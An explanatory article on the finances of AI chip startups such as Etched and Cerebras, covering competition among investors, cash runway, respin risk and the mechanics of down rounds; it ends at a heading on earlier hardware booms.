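Even a startup with a faster chip has to overcome Nvidia's long-standing advantages in software and supply. Nvidia released CUDA, its system for programming its chips, in 2007, and developers have written most AI software for it since. A customer who changes suppliers has to adapt this software and test it again. Nvidia can also order memory and factory capacity in quantities that no startup can match, as its partnership with SK Group shows.

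The software advantage is larger in training, where researchers constantly try new methods, than in inference. A company that serves one popular model to millions of users needs only that model to run well, and can justify months of engineering to make it cheaper to run. Etched had a range of models running within 40 days, which suggests the work is manageable, at least for the startup's own engineers.

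The supply problem is harder to avoid, but some designs reduce it. Groq's chips used SRAM, so they didn't need the high-bandwidth memory that Nvidia buys in bulk. But SRAM limits how much data each chip can hold. If each chip holds half a gigabyte, a 70-gigabyte model needs 140 chips. Positron plans to use a cheaper type of memory common in phones and laptops. MatX combines SRAM with high-bandwidth memory, which adds capacity but means it has to compete with Nvidia for supply.

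### Chips for last year's models

AI models change faster than chips do, so a chip designer has to guess what models will look like in two or three years. The more closely a chip fits one kind of model, the more speed it gains, but the more it loses if the guess is wrong. Taalas, a Toronto startup, has gone furthest in this direction by building a model permanently into the chip. Its first product, in early 2026, contained Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that Meta had released in July 2024. Taalas tries to keep up with new models by making new chips quickly, with a reasoning model planned for the spring and a more powerful model for the winter.

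Etched moved from chips for specific models to more general chips. This lowers the risk that a new kind of model makes its chips useless, but it also removes part of the original reason to expect them to beat Nvidia's, which are general too.

### Investors bidding against each other

Prices can rise without any change in a company's prospects if more investors compete for the same shares. Stanford and colleagues attribute the high AI valuations of early 2026 partly to "competitive pressure from investors", and their data fit this explanation. Investors' stake in an AI company in the median late round fell from 8.7 percent in 2025 to 6.0 percent. Walker and Neville (2026) report in *Carta Data Minute* that the most expensive 5 percent of Series A rounds in the second quarter had valuations above half a billion dollars. Walker suggested that very large funds might be competing for a small set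 of founders with impressive backgrounds.

Competition can lead to overpayment even when investors estimate values correctly on average. Suppose a company is worth $12 billion and five funds estimate its value at $6, $9, $12, $15 and $18 billion. If they bid openly, the most optimistic fund wins at just over $15 billion, when the second-most optimistic drops out, and overpays by about a quarter. Experienced investors bid less than their estimates to avoid this, but an investor who is afraid of missing the next Nvidia may not. In a public market, skeptics could bet against the shares and push the price down. They can't easily do this with a private company, so the $6 billion estimate has no effect on the price.

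Fear of missing out can be rational. A fund can lose only what it invests, while one enormous success can pay for many failures, so missing that success may cost more than backing a failure. This reasoning works well at low prices. An investor who bought Groq shares at a $2.8 billion valuation could make six times her money without an extraordinary outcome. But investors who bought Etched shares in August would need the company to be worth $263 billion to make ten times their money, assuming 20 percent dilution.

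### Evidence that would settle the question

The most useful evidence would be repeat orders from customers who own no shares in the startup. A first order may be a trial or a negotiating tactic, but a customer who buys a second, larger batch has tested the chips on its own work. Etched's contracts would be much stronger evidence if the company named the buyers and published the delivery dates and cancellation terms.

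Gross margins after deliveries begin would help investors check the second most important assumption in the calculation, the net margin. A startup could plausibly reach a net margin of 25 percent if it sells racks at a gross margin of 50 percent while paying market prices for memory, but not if its gross margin is 20 percent, whatever its revenue. The chip's results on AI models released after its design was final would show how well the designers predicted what those models would need.

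Comparing valuations across companies would help measure how much bidding raises them. If investors are paying for progress, valuations should fall for startups that miss deadlines or lose customers and rise for their rivals. If valuations rise together regardless of who has a working chip, or double within weeks without new results, investors are probably responding to each other. Based on public evidence, Etched's July and August rounds look more like the second case.

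## How long does money last in a company that makes chips?

Competition among investors makes a quick second round possible, but a chip startup may also need the money sooner than its bank balance suggests. Runway is the time until a company's cash runs out at its planned spending. Burn is the amount by which its cash falls each month, after counting what customers pay. The usual estimate is

runway in months = cash ÷ monthly burn

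This works fairly well for a software company, which mostly pays salaries and spends about the same amount every month. A chip company also has a few very large bills, and most of them arrive months before its customers pay for anything.

### From 33 months to 11

Suppose a startup has $500 million and spends $15 million a month on engineers, software and offices. It seems to have enough money for 33 months. However, it will soon spend $50 million to tape out its first chip. It must then pay $250 million in advance for memory and for wafers, the silicon discs on which the factory makes the chips. If the first version has a fault, a respin will cost another $30 million.

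| Bill added | Cash left for monthly spending | Runway |
|---|---|---|
| None | $500m | 33.3 months |
| Tape-out, $50m | $450m | 30.0 months |
| Wafers and memory, $250m | $200m | 13.3 months |
| Respin, $30m | $170m | 11.3 months |

If customers start paying at the end of month 12, the startup has just enough money without a respin, with $20 million left. With a respin, the money runs out before then. The respin also delays customers' payments, say by six months. By the end of month 18, the startup would need to have spent $600 million, $100 million more than it has. The respin turns a $20 million surplus into a $100 million shortfall, so its full cost is $120 million. Three-quarters of this is ordinary spending during the delay.

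The $250 million buys parts that the startup can later sell in finished racks, so when the startup pays it, the accounts show an asset and the reported loss leaves it out. But that money is no longer available for engineers' salaries, and a respin may make some of the wafers it bought worthless. Factories build a chip's transistors first and add the metal wiring on top, so they can sometimes finish half-made wafers to the corrected design if only the wiring is wrong, but must scrap them if the transistors are wrong.

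A better method than dividing cash by monthly spending is to list the payments and receipts for each month and find the first month in which cash falls below zero. The company must also allow time to raise money. If that takes six months, a startup with 13 months of runway should start after seven, even if it recently announced a $500 million round.

### From design to payment

The next table shows the steps from a chip's first design work to the customer's payment. The times are rough figures for an advanced AI chip, and the costs are the hypothetical startup's.

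| Step | What the company pays for | Rough time | Cost in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design and verification | Engineers, design software, simulations | 18–30 months | $15m a month |
| Tape-out and first wafers | Masks and a small batch of chips | 3–5 months | $50m |
| Testing | Laboratory work on the first chips | 2–4 months | Part of monthly spending |
| Respin, if necessary | New masks, wafers and tests | 4–8 months | $30m |
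| Volume production | Wafers, memory and packaging | 4–6 months | $250m |
| Racks and customer trials | Power supplies, cooling, networking, support | 2–6 months | Depends on orders |
| Payment | Nothing new, but salaries continue | 1–3 months | Part of monthly spending |

Masks are the plates that carry the pattern for each layer of a chip, and an advanced chip needs dozens. Packaging joins the processor to its memory. Many AI chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit right beside the processor, and connecting the stacks to the processor takes special equipment that few factories have.

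Without a respin, the steps from tape-out to payment take 12 to 24 months, so the startup in the example was counting on the fastest case. A company can save time by ordering wafers in bulk before it has finished testing the first chips, but it then risks paying for thousands of chips with the same fault.

Real costs vary with the manufacturing process, the size of the chip and how much of the design the company buys from others. Companies rarely publish the cost of each step. In its prospectus, Cerebras (2026) includes tape-outs, mask sets and prototype parts in its research and development costs but doesn't give separate amounts. Its total research and development spending was $243 million in 2025, or $20 million a month, up from $13 million a month in 2024, so the example's $15 million is realistic for a company of that kind. Etched had raised about $920 million by the end of June 2026,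 shortly before it shipped its first rack, which gives a rough upper limit for what it spent to get that far.

Building up sales can take much longer than developing the chip. The founders of Cerebras began work on their idea in 2015. The company delivered its first systems in 2020 and a second generation in 2022, but its revenue that year was only $24.6 million. Revenue reached $290 million in 2024, after ChatGPT had created a large market for AI chips.

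SiMa.ai, which makes low-power AI chips for robots, drones and cars, raised $150 million in September 2026, partly for hardware due in the first half of 2028, according to *SiMa.ai raises $150m at $1.45bn valuation to rival Nvidia at the edge* (Dina, 2026). Investors are therefore paying 15 to 21 months before the hardware is due, and longer before customers pay for it. SiMa.ai had raised $85 million 14 months earlier. If it spent all of that before the new round, it used about $6 million a month on top of its revenue. At that rate, $150 million would last 25 months, until about October 2028, which is only a few months after the latest planned delivery date and leaves nothing for a tape-out or production. Revenue from its existing products, which the company doesn't publish, may cover part of the gap. Otherwise, it will probably have to raise money again before the new hardware has earned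 much.

### How often does the first chip work?

Siemens EDA, which sells chip-design software, surveys engineers every two years with the Wilson Research Group. Only 5 percent of those working on chips in 2026 reported that the first manufactured version was good enough to go into production, known as first-silicon success, down from 14.4 percent in 2024, according to Siemens EDA's *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026). Most needed several versions.

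Flaherty reports in *Astonishing and shocking drop in first silicon success* that earlier surveys found first-silicon success rates of 32 percent in 2020 and 24 percent in 2022. But Siemens changed how it recruited participants in 2024, so part of the fall between 2022 and 2024 may come from asking different people. The 2024 and 2026 surveys used the same method.

Siemens EDA's *2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) had 320 participants who worked on these chips. If all of them answered the question, 5 percent is 16 people, and sampling error means the true rate could be between about 3 and 8 percent. The survey counts engineers rather than projects. Many of them worked on processors and AI accelerators, which are among the hardest chips to get right, so the result is less representative of the whole industry but more relevant to AI chip startups. Siemens sells tools for finding faults,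 which gives it a commercial reason to stress the problem. Even if the true rate were three times as high, a startup that budgets for no respin would be planning for an unlikely outcome.

Positron, which plans to start production within months of its tape-out, has left itself almost no time for a respin.

Harry Foster, the Siemens scientist who presented the results, warns against blaming any single cause. Errors in the chip's logic remain a major reason for respins, but respondents also reported problems with power, timing, security and firmware, the software built into the chip. Teams already spend about half a project's time on verification, checking the design before the factory makes the chip, and most projects are behind schedule.

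More verification can still be worth the delay. In the example, another month costs $15 million and a respin costs $120 million, so the extra month pays for itself if it lowers the chance of a respin by at least 12.5 percentage points.

A failed first version of a chip may still run AI models well enough to impress customers and investors while engineers prepare the next one. A company can therefore announce "working silicon" without having achieved first-silicon success, and investors have reason to ask whether the version in the laboratory is the one the company will sell.

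### Where Cerebras's cash went

Cerebras listed its shares in May 2026, so it has to publish accounts that other AI chip startups keep private. The 2024 and 2025 figures in this table come from its prospectus, and those for the first half of 2026 come from the results it published in August (Cerebras, 2026).

| | 2024 | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash from operations | +$452m | −$10m | −$47m |
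| Part due to customer deposits | +$640m | −$286m | −$112m |
| Spending on property and equipment | −$23m | −$383m | −$549m |
| Cash flow after equipment | +$429m | −$393m | −$596m |
| Average per month | +$36m | −$33m | −$99m |

Cerebras's reported profits and losses were a poor guide to how long its money would last. Its net profit of $238 million in 2025 included a one-time accounting gain of $363 million that brought in no cash. In the first half of 2026 it reported a loss of $465 million, of which $387 million was pay in shares rather than cash.

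Estimates of how long a company's cash will last also vary widely with the spending counted and the period used. At the end of 2025, Cerebras had $1.34 billion in cash and securities. Its operations had used $10 million that year, a rate at which the money would have lasted 133 years. With equipment spending included, it would have lasted 41 months. At the rate Cerebras spent over the next six months, it would have lasted 13 months.

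Much of the new spending was a choice Cerebras could make because it had raised more money. It received about $1 billion from a sale of preferred stock in early 2026, another $1 billion as a loan from OpenAI and $6.2 billion from its IPO. It also needed the equipment because OpenAI had agreed to a deal worth more than $20 billion for computing power, which Cerebras largely provides as a cloud service. A company that rents out a rack takes years to get its money back, whereas one that sells the rack gets it back when the customer pays.

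Cerebras's inventory looks small because the company reclassifies systems as equipment when it installs them in its own data centers. Inventory rose from $64 million in December to $89 million in March, then fell to $33 million in June, according to data from the SEC, the US securities regulator. Over the same six months, the value of its equipment more than doubled to $987 million. Someone who looked only at inventory would have thought that hardware was tying up less cash.

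Cerebras's commitments are also easy to underestimate. At the end of 2025, it had just $7 million in purchase contracts that it couldn't cancel and that had more than a year to run. That excludes shorter contracts, and Cerebras says it generally has no long-term capacity agreements with its suppliers. This keeps its fixed bills low but gives it less protection in a shortage. It owed far more on its leases, with $319 million in fixed payments, mostly for data centers and offices. The lease liabilities on its balance sheet then grew from $262 million to $569 million by June.

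### Customers who pay early

Cerebras got through 2024 and 2025 largely on its customers' money. Its operations brought in $442 million over the two years, and $354 million of this was deposits for products it hadn't yet delivered. The deposits arrived in 2024 and made the company look as if it generated plenty of cash. In 2025 it delivered systems that customers had already paid for, which produced revenue but little new cash. A startup that treats a year of large deposits as normal will overestimate its runway.

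The deposits came from very few customers. G42, a technology group in Abu Dhabi, accounted for 85 percent of revenue in 2024. In 2025, G42 and the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, also in Abu Dhabi, together accounted for 86 percent. A decision by either customer can move hundreds of millions of dollars from one year to the next.

OpenAI has since become Cerebras's most important customer. It is also a lender and may become a large shareholder. Its loan carries 6 percent interest, but OpenAI waives the interest on any part that Cerebras repays with computing power or hardware. Cerebras also gave OpenAI a warrant, a right to buy up to 33.4 million shares for almost nothing. OpenAI can buy all of them only if it purchases 2 gigawatts of computing capacity, and it has agreed to 750 megawatts so far.

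At the IPO price of $185, those shares would be worth $6.2 billion. Cerebras sold only slightly more shares, 34.5 million, in the IPO itself. The warrant rewards OpenAI for its purchases as well as its $1 billion loan, so only part of it is a cost of borrowing. But it shows how much a customer with bargaining power can ask for. Warrants also lower reported revenue, because accountants treat them as a discount. They are one reason Cerebras reported a second-quarter gross margin of 14 percent, but 41 percent on its own adjusted measure.

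By November, Cerebras had $26.1 billion of contracted work and had secured 700 megawatts of data center capacity for delivery by the end of 2027, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Cerebras Systems CBRS Q3 2026* (2026). The contracted work is about 27 times the adjusted revenue Cerebras expects for 2026. These contracts make it easier to raise money, but they don't provide cash to pay suppliers today because Cerebras has to build and install the machines first. The OpenAI contract sets deadlines for that work.

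### Scarce memory

A growing chip company needs more cash even if every sale is profitable. The amount tied up in production is roughly

monthly cost of production × months between paying suppliers and being paid

A startup that builds $20 million of racks a month and waits nine months for its money has $180 million tied up. If orders double, it needs another $180 million.

The 2026 memory shortage raises both parts of this formula. Higher prices increase the cost of each rack, and memory makers that ask for deposits lengthen the wait. If $100 million of the example's $250 million prepayment is for memory, a 50 percent rise in memory prices adds $50 million and cuts the runway from 13.3 to 10 months.

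Going without memory can be worse than paying the extra $50 million. If finished processors sit in a warehouse for four months because the memory hasn't arrived, the startup spends $60 million on its usual costs and its customers pay four months late. A startup may therefore sign a supply contract for more memory than its confirmed orders require, although it will be left with expensive memory if more orders don't come.

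Two chip startups with the same cash and the same number of engineers can have quite different runways if only one has a design that needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Cerebras reported in August that it doesn't use HBM, TSMC's 3-nanometer process, or CoWoS, the packaging method TSMC uses to join processors and HBM, all of which were in short supply. Its chips take up an entire wafer and hold 44 gigabytes of memory on the chip. Cerebras still depends on TSMC for wafers, but it doesn't have to outbid Nvidia for HBM.

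### Money without new shares

A startup can extend its runway in ways other than selling shares. The next table uses the earlier example of the startup with $200 million left after its tape-out and prepayments, which is enough for 13.3 months. The terms are invented but plausible.

| Source | Amount | New runway | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| New shares at a $1.9bn pre-money valuation | $100m | 20.0 months | 5% of the company |
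| Customer prepayment | $100m | 15.3 to 20.0 months | A discount or warrants, and a duty to deliver |
| Loan secured on equipment, 12% interest | $100m | 18.8 months | $1m a month, then $100m back |
| Government grant | $20m | 14.7 months | Conditions, paperwork and often late payment |
| License for a chip design | $20m | 14.7 months | Engineers' time, and perhaps a new competitor |

A $100 million prepayment covers 20 months of spending only if the startup has already bought the parts for that customer's racks. If it still has to spend $70 million on those parts, only $30 million is left for other expenses.

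Chip startups find it hard to borrow when they most need the money. A lender wants equipment it can sell if the borrower fails, but few buyers want racks whose only supplier has just gone out of business. Racks rented out under a long contract are better security, because the lender can rely on the customer's payments.

The credit line that Cerebras arranged in April 2026 shows how much an IPO can change a company's access to credit. Before the IPO, Cerebras could use up to $250 million, only to guarantee payments to data center landlords and developers, and had to put up cash as security. The line therefore gave it almost no extra money to spend. After the IPO and some further conditions, the limit rose to $850 million for general purposes, at 2.25 percentage points above a benchmark interest rate. The lenders took a claim on most of the company's assets and required at least $150 million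 in free cash and unused credit at the end of each quarter. A borrower can breach such a requirement while it still has cash, so any runway calculation should subtract the minimum from the cash figure.

Grants usually pay for specific research or manufacturing work, and many governments pay only after the company has spent its own money. Grants therefore suit projects the company would have done anyway. Licensing can bring in money without manufacturing costs, since the customer pays to make the chip. Tenstorrent already licenses its designs, and SiMa.ai plans to offer designs alongside its next chips. But a startup whose only advantage is its design may not want other companies to use it.

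The cost of raising money by selling shares depends on what those shares are worth later. At Etched's August valuation, raising $100 million meant giving up less than half a percent of the company, which makes shares look like the cheapest source of money. But if the share price triples in five years, those shares will be worth $300 million, and the earlier holders will have given up a gain of $200 million. Interest on a 12 percent loan of the same size would have cost $60 million over that period. If Etched fails, the shares will have cost the earlier holders almost nothing, while a lender would still want its money back. Selling shares is therefore the right choice for a company that can't be sure its chip will sell, even if its founders are optimistic.

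### When a second round helps

Etched doesn't publish its cash balance, but a rough calculation suggests why $300 million might not have been enough in July. At $500,000 a year each, including software and offices, its 400 or so employees cost about $17 million a month. If it also has to build $1 billion worth of racks for customers who have signed contracts, the racks would cost $600 million at a gross margin of 40 percent, which is similar to Cerebras's adjusted margin. The July round alone would have paid for only half of the racks. The two summer rounds together would pay for all of them and leave $400 million, enough to cover employee costs for 24 months.

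If customers paid half of the $1 billion in advance, however, Etched would need $100 million of its own money for the racks, and the rest of the July round would have covered 12 months of other spending. Money left from earlier rounds would extend that period. Etched's need for the August round therefore depends on its payment terms, and an outsider would learn more from those terms than from the size of the contracts.

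Higher spending can also use up the new money. Suppose the startup with $200 million and a burn of $15 million a month raises another $300 million. If its spending stays the same, its runway grows from 13 to 33 months. If it hires quickly and its burn rises to $35 million a month, its runway is 14 months, only one more than before the round. The company must then raise $490 million in its next round, instead of $210 million, to fund another 14 months. Salaries and leases are also harder to cut than a hardware order that the company hasn't placed yet.

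Faster spending can be justified if customers have committed to pay for what it produces. Cerebras tripled its monthly outflow in early 2026, but it mostly bought equipment for which it had contracts. It would be in a much weaker position if it had spent the same amount hoping to find customers later.

A prudent second round for the startup in the first example would raise about $190 million. The startup has $500 million, but it needs $600 million to reach its first customer payments after one respin and a six-month delay, and another $90 million to keep going for six months if those payments are late. It should preferably raise the money before the first chips come back from the factory and investors learn whether they work.

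## What happens when the next round comes at a lower price?

A chip startup can make progress after raising money at a high valuation and still be unable to sell new shares at the same price. Suppose a company with 100 million shares sold the newest ones at $210 each, valuing it at $21 billion. A year later, its chip needs a respin, similar public companies have lost value, and new investors offer $84 a share. If the company accepts, the sale is a down round, meaning that the new shares sell for less than those in the previous round.

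Founders and existing investors often resist a lower price. The founders would give up more of the company for the same cash, and venture funds would have to report a lower value for their stakes, perhaps while raising their next fund. In *The Myth of Down Rounds*, an opinion article in a Stanford student newspaper, Ojjeh (2026) adds that fund managers earn a yearly fee of about 2 percent of a fund's size, so a larger next fund pays them long before any investment does.

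The company has $600 million in cash and spends $35 million a month, so its money will last about 17 months. After nine months of looking for an investor who will pay $210, it has eight months left. New investors can see this in its accounts and may no longer offer even $84.

A very high valuation makes a lower-priced next round more likely. Walker (2026) reports in *The Key Balance Between Capital Raised and Company Valuation* that the median startup has raised a total of 22 to 28 percent of its latest post-money valuation. Etched had raised 9 percent of its valuation after its August round. Walker warns that a company with a massive valuation and little capital has to "execute flawlessly just to stay solvent".

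### Who bears the loss

Investors' preferred stock usually comes with some protection against a down round. Each preferred share converts into a number of common shares equal to the price the investor paid divided by a "conversion price". The two prices are equal at first, so each preferred share converts into one common share. A down round lowers the conversion price, so each preferred share then converts into more than one.

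Bennett, Dorsey and colleagues (2025), in *Venture Capital 2025*, describe "broad-based weighted-average" protection as standard in the United States. The formula in NVCA's *Amended and Restated Certificate of Incorporation*, a model document from the US venture capital trade association, is

CP2 = CP1 × (A + B) / (A + C)

- CP1 = conversion price before the new round
- CP2 = conversion price after it
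- A = all shares before the round, counting outstanding options and treating preferred stock as converted
- B = shares the new money would have bought at CP1
- C = shares the company actually issues for that money

In the example, the company sells 10 million shares at $84 and raises $840 million, which would have bought 4 million shares at $210. The new conversion price is

$210 × (100m + 4m) / (100m + 10m) = $198.55

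Each share bought at $210 now converts into 1.06 common shares. Under the harsher "full ratchet", the conversion price falls to $84 and each share converts into 2.5, even if the company sells only a few shares at the lower price.

The next table divides the company's $9.24 billion post-money valuation as if all preferred stock had converted to common stock, as it usually does in an IPO. The table assumes that the latest investors paid $700 million at $210 a share and that all earlier investors paid less than $84 a share.

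| Holder | No protection | Weighted average | Full ratchet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest investors, who paid $700m | $280m | $296m | $670m |
| New investors, who paid $840m | $840m | $839m | $803m |
| Founders, employees and earlier investors | $8,120m | $8,106m | $7,767m |

The latest investors bear nearly all of their own loss under the weighted average, while the full ratchet shifts most of it to other holders. With the full ratchet, the new investors would also lose $37 million immediately, so they would probably insist on a lower price. At $79.66 a share, the new investors' stake would be worth the full $840 million. The ratchet would then restore the latest investors' full $700 million, and the founders, employees and earlier investors would bear the whole $420 million loss.

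Full ratchets are rare. Wilson Sonsini's *The Entrepreneurs Report* (2026), which covers financings the law firm worked on, shows none in down rounds from 2021 to 2025. At least 95 percent of those rounds used the broad-based formula. A narrow-based formula includes fewer shares in A, so it protects investors more. If A were only 50 million in the example, the conversion price would fall to $189.

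Each series of preferred stock has its own conversion price, so a company that has raised several rounds in quick succession may have to adjust more than one. A price 60 percent below Etched's August price would also be below what the July investors paid. Holders can agree to waive the adjustment, and new investors may demand a waiver before they invest.

The formula doesn't change the liquidation preference. If somebody bought the company for $9.24 billion, the latest investors could take back their $700 million instead of converting.

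### Terms that come with the new money

New investors in a down round often want extra terms as well as a low price. Wilson Sonsini's figures for Series B and later rounds show how often they got two of the most common ones.

| Term | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senior preference, down rounds | 64% | 38% | 63% | 46% |
| Senior preference, up rounds | 26% | 20% | 13% | 12% |
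| Pay-to-play, down rounds | 43% | 10% | 27% | 42% |
| Pay-to-play, up rounds | 4% | 4% | 2% | 2% |

The figures for down rounds vary a lot from year to year, probably because some years had few down rounds. The 2022 percentages would fit a sample of about 14.

A senior preference repays the new investors before the earlier ones. Suppose earlier investors have put in $1.9 billion, new investors add $840 million, and the company later sells for $1.5 billion. If all investors rank equally, each gets back 55 cents per dollar. If the new investors rank first, they get all their money back and the earlier ones get 35 cents per dollar.

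A pay-to-play term penalizes existing investors who don't buy their part of the new round. In the NVCA model, the company gives investors at least ten days' notice, and the preferred stock of those who don't take part converts to common stock. Some contracts also give them less than one common share for each preferred share. Investors could once avoid this extra penalty by converting voluntarily just before the round, but the NVCA added a clause that blocks this, according to Gibson Dunn's *The Latest Pay-to-Play Non-Circumvention Provisions in the NVCA Model Documents*.

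Pay-to-play hurts small early funds most. In the example, the latest investors own 3.3 percent of the company and would have to buy $28 million of the new shares to keep a $700 million preference, which is an easy decision. A seed fund that owns 5 percent after investing $10 million would have to buy $42 million of the new shares to keep a $10 million preference, and it may not have the money.

Pay-to-play has recently become more common even though prices are rising. Cooley's *Q3 2026 Venture Financing Report* (2026) reports it in 11.1 percent of the law firm's deals that quarter, the highest rate since the firm began counting in 2014. That is only 18 of 162 deals, so a few deals can change the rate noticeably.

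### Options and jobs

Employees can lose more than investors because their common shares have no liquidation preference. If appraisers value a common share at 30 percent of a preferred share, an engineer hired after the $210 round has options with an exercise price of $63. After the down round, a common share is worth about $25. She would have to pay $630,000 for 10,000 shares, while a colleague hired a week after the down round could buy the same number for their current value of $252,000. The company can lower her exercise price or give her new options, but new options dilute everyone else.

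A down round may also raise less than the company needs. The startup in the previous section needed $490 million to fund 14 months at $35 million a month. If investors offer only $250 million, it has to cut its spending to about $18 million a month to last the same 14 months. It can't easily cancel leases or wafer orders, so much of the saving has to come from layoffs. Losing the engineers who check the design or write the software could delay the chip that customers are waiting for.

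### Keeping the headline valuation

A company can avoid announcing a lower valuation by giving investors something other than a lower price. One option is a bridge note, a loan that turns into shares at the next priced round, usually at a discount. The company doesn't have to set a new valuation until then. If the next round is priced at $210 a share and the discount is 20 percent, the lenders pay $168 a share, but the announced price is still $210.

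Wilson Sonsini found that in the first half of 2026, 81 percent of convertible notes issued after a company's first preferred stock round converted at a discount. About three-quarters of those discounts were 20 percent or more, and 12 percent of the notes included warrants. The median note was only $2 million to $3 million, so a large chip company's terms could be different.

Warrants can also hide a price cut in an ordinary sale of shares. A customer that pays $210 for a share and gets a warrant to buy another for almost nothing has effectively paid about $105 a share. An optional clause in the NVCA model charter exempts shares issued in strategic partnerships from the anti-dilution formula, so such a deal might not trigger an adjustment.

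A large liquidation preference is the most expensive substitute for a lower price. The next table compares two ways the example company could raise $840 million, by selling shares at $84 with a standard 1X preference or at $210 with a senior 2X preference. For simplicity, it leaves out anti-dilution adjustments.

| Company later sells for | New investors, $84 and 1X | All others | New investors, $210 and 2X | All others |
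|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2.0bn | $0.84bn | $1.16bn | $1.68bn | $0.32bn |
| $9.2bn | $0.84bn | $8.40bn | $1.68bn | $7.56bn |
| $18.5bn | $1.68bn | $16.80bn | $1.68bn | $16.80bn |
| $40.0bn | $3.64bn | $36.36bn | $1.68bn | $38.32bn |

The founders and other existing holders are better off with the down round unless the company sells for more than $18.5 billion, which is more than twice what the new investors think it is worth. An IPO could make the 2X deal cheaper for them, unless the new investors also got a ratchet or a veto. Deals with a 2X preference are currently uncommon, and Cooley found a 1X preference in 97.5 percent of its third-quarter deals.

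### When nobody wants to go first

A down round requires someone willing to buy the shares. In *Financing Risk and Innovation*, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2017) explain how a sound company can fail to find a buyer at any price. They define financing risk as the risk that investors won't fund a project's next stage even though the project would be as valuable as before if fully funded.

The numbers they use for their charts make a good example if read as millions of dollars. A startup needs $100 million a year. Each year it has a 50 percent chance of finding an acquirer, a 20 percent chance of failing and a 30 percent chance of needing another $100 million. An acquirer pays $300 million if the startup could raise money elsewhere, but only $100 million if it couldn't, because the startup then has to accept what it is offered. Investors require a 10 percent annual return.

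| What investors expect from other investors | Value of the project after this year's $100m |
|---|---|
| They will always fund it | +$50m |
| They are investing now, with an 80% chance of continuing next year | +$23m |
| They have stopped, with a 20% chance of returning next year | −$35m |

The technology and its chance of failure are the same in every row. In the last row, an investor would lose money on average even if its $100 million bought the whole company, so every investor refuses, and their refusal makes their pessimism correct.

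This result depends on the acquirer paying less. If the price stayed at $300 million, a 50 percent chance of receiving it next year would be worth $136 million today, so investing $100 million would make sense even if nobody else invested later. The next investor could reason the same way, so the fear that funding would dry up would be unfounded. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf mention that nervous employees might also leave and customers might delay purchases. For chip startups, delayed purchases may matter more than lower offers from acquirers.

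Financing risk is greatest for companies that need large rounds. If the startup needed only $40 million a year, an investment would pay off even if other investors stopped funding it, so investors would have no reason to stop. With these numbers, the risk begins when the startup needs about $67 million a year. The risk also grows with the number of rounds, and a chip startup may need one each for a tape-out, a respin, production and the next chip. If it has an 80 percent chance of finding willing investors each time, it has only a 41 percent chance of finding them all four times.

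More money at the start reduces the risk but can be wasteful. In the example, a startup that receives $200 million has a 20 percent chance of failing in the first year and spending the second $100 million anyway, an expected loss of about $18 million in today's money. Milestone tranches avoid some of this waste, but they rarely cover more than one future financing, according to Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf.

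Without a binding commitment, an investor is safe only if it can fund the company indefinitely. At a 10 percent annual return, that takes capital of ten times the company's yearly need, or $7 billion for a company that needs $700 million a year. Having enough for a second payment isn't sufficient, because the investor will face the same bad odds when that payment is due.

The theory gives chip startups a good reason to raise a second round while investors are willing. But a second round that doubles the share price, as Etched's August round did, also makes a later down round more likely.

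Financing risk is hard to observe, since a good company without money looks much like a bad one. The model also doesn't explain why investors' mood changes. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf cite their own earlier finding that startups funded in booms fail more often but are worth more when they succeed, which suggests that investors take on more experimental projects when they expect others to keep investing. AI startups depend heavily on the current mood. According to PitchBook, AI accounted for 82.7 percent of US venture deal value in the first three quarters of 2026, and most new commitments to funds went to large, established managers. Those managers can support a company for longer than small funds can, but if a few of them changed their minds, it would affect many startups at once.

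### How common are down rounds?

Down rounds peaked at 22 percent of Carta customers' rounds in 2023. The rate fell to just under 14 percent in the last quarter of 2025, its lowest in three years, and to 11.4 percent in the first quarter of 2026, about the same as in 2019 and 2020.

The peak came later in PitchBook's data. As of August 2025, 15.9 percent of the year's deals had been down rounds, the highest rate in a decade, according to Fortune's *Startup down rounds are at a ten-year high according to PitchBook data* (2025). The two companies cover different startups, which may explain the difference. Both companies' data show a decline since then. Flat and down rounds together made up 13.1 percent of PitchBook's deals in the second quarter of 2026, TNW reported.

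Law firms' figures are lower still. Cooley's *Q1 2026 Venture Financing Report* (2026) puts down rounds at 13.2 percent of the firm's deals in the last quarter of 2025. That share fell to 7.7 percent in the third quarter of 2026. At Wilson Sonsini, down rounds made up about 3 percent of Series B and later rounds in the second quarter.

These rates leave out companies that avoid raising money or can't. The *Q4 2025 PitchBook-NVCA Venture Monitor* (2026) reports that 41 percent of US unicorns at the end of 2025 had last raised money in 2022 or earlier. Many of their official valuations are probably out of date. Existing shares of startups that last raised in 2021 or 2022 trade 54 to 59 percent below the price in that round, according to PitchBook figures reported by TNW. The financial technology company Brex, valued at $12.3 billion during the pandemic, later sold itself to Capital One for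 $5.2 billion, 58 percent less.

### The case for accepting a lower price

A down round gives the company cash, new employees cheaper options, and the next round a lower price to beat, although Ojjeh writes that it "benefits no one". The extra dilution is smaller than founders may fear. In the first example, raising $840 million dilutes existing holders by 9.1 percent at $84 a share, compared with 3.8 percent at $210. The weighted-average adjustment takes only another 0.15 percentage points from the founders, employees and earlier investors.

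Lower prices have also become normal when companies go public. The *Q2 2025 PitchBook-NVCA Venture Monitor* found that nearly every large listing in the first half of 2025 was priced well below the company's highest private valuation.

Some companies have recovered completely. Facebook sold shares to Microsoft at a $15 billion valuation in 2007 and to the investment firm DST at $10 billion in 2009, then went public at about $104 billion in 2012. Square went public in 2015 below its last private share price, and its shares had passed that price by 2017. Both are famous successes, and neither had to pay to develop a chip before it could sell anything. SambaNova, whose valuation fell before rising to $11 billion, is a closer comparison for AI chip startups.

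A down round is most useful if it raises enough to reach the next important result, such as a working respin or a large repeat order. If it pays for only half of a respin, the company will soon need another round and will have less progress to show investors. Founders who accept a lower price while they still have a year of cash can refuse a 2X liquidation preference, but they probably can't if they wait until they have two months left.

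## What happened to valuations in earlier hardware booms?

Down rounds often hit a whole industry at once. Several times, venture investors have rushed into a new kind of hardware and then found that most of their companies were worth less than they had paid, even when the hardware sold well. This happened with disk drives between 1977 and 1984, optical networking between 1998 and 2002, and clean energy between 2006 and 2011.

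### Disk drives

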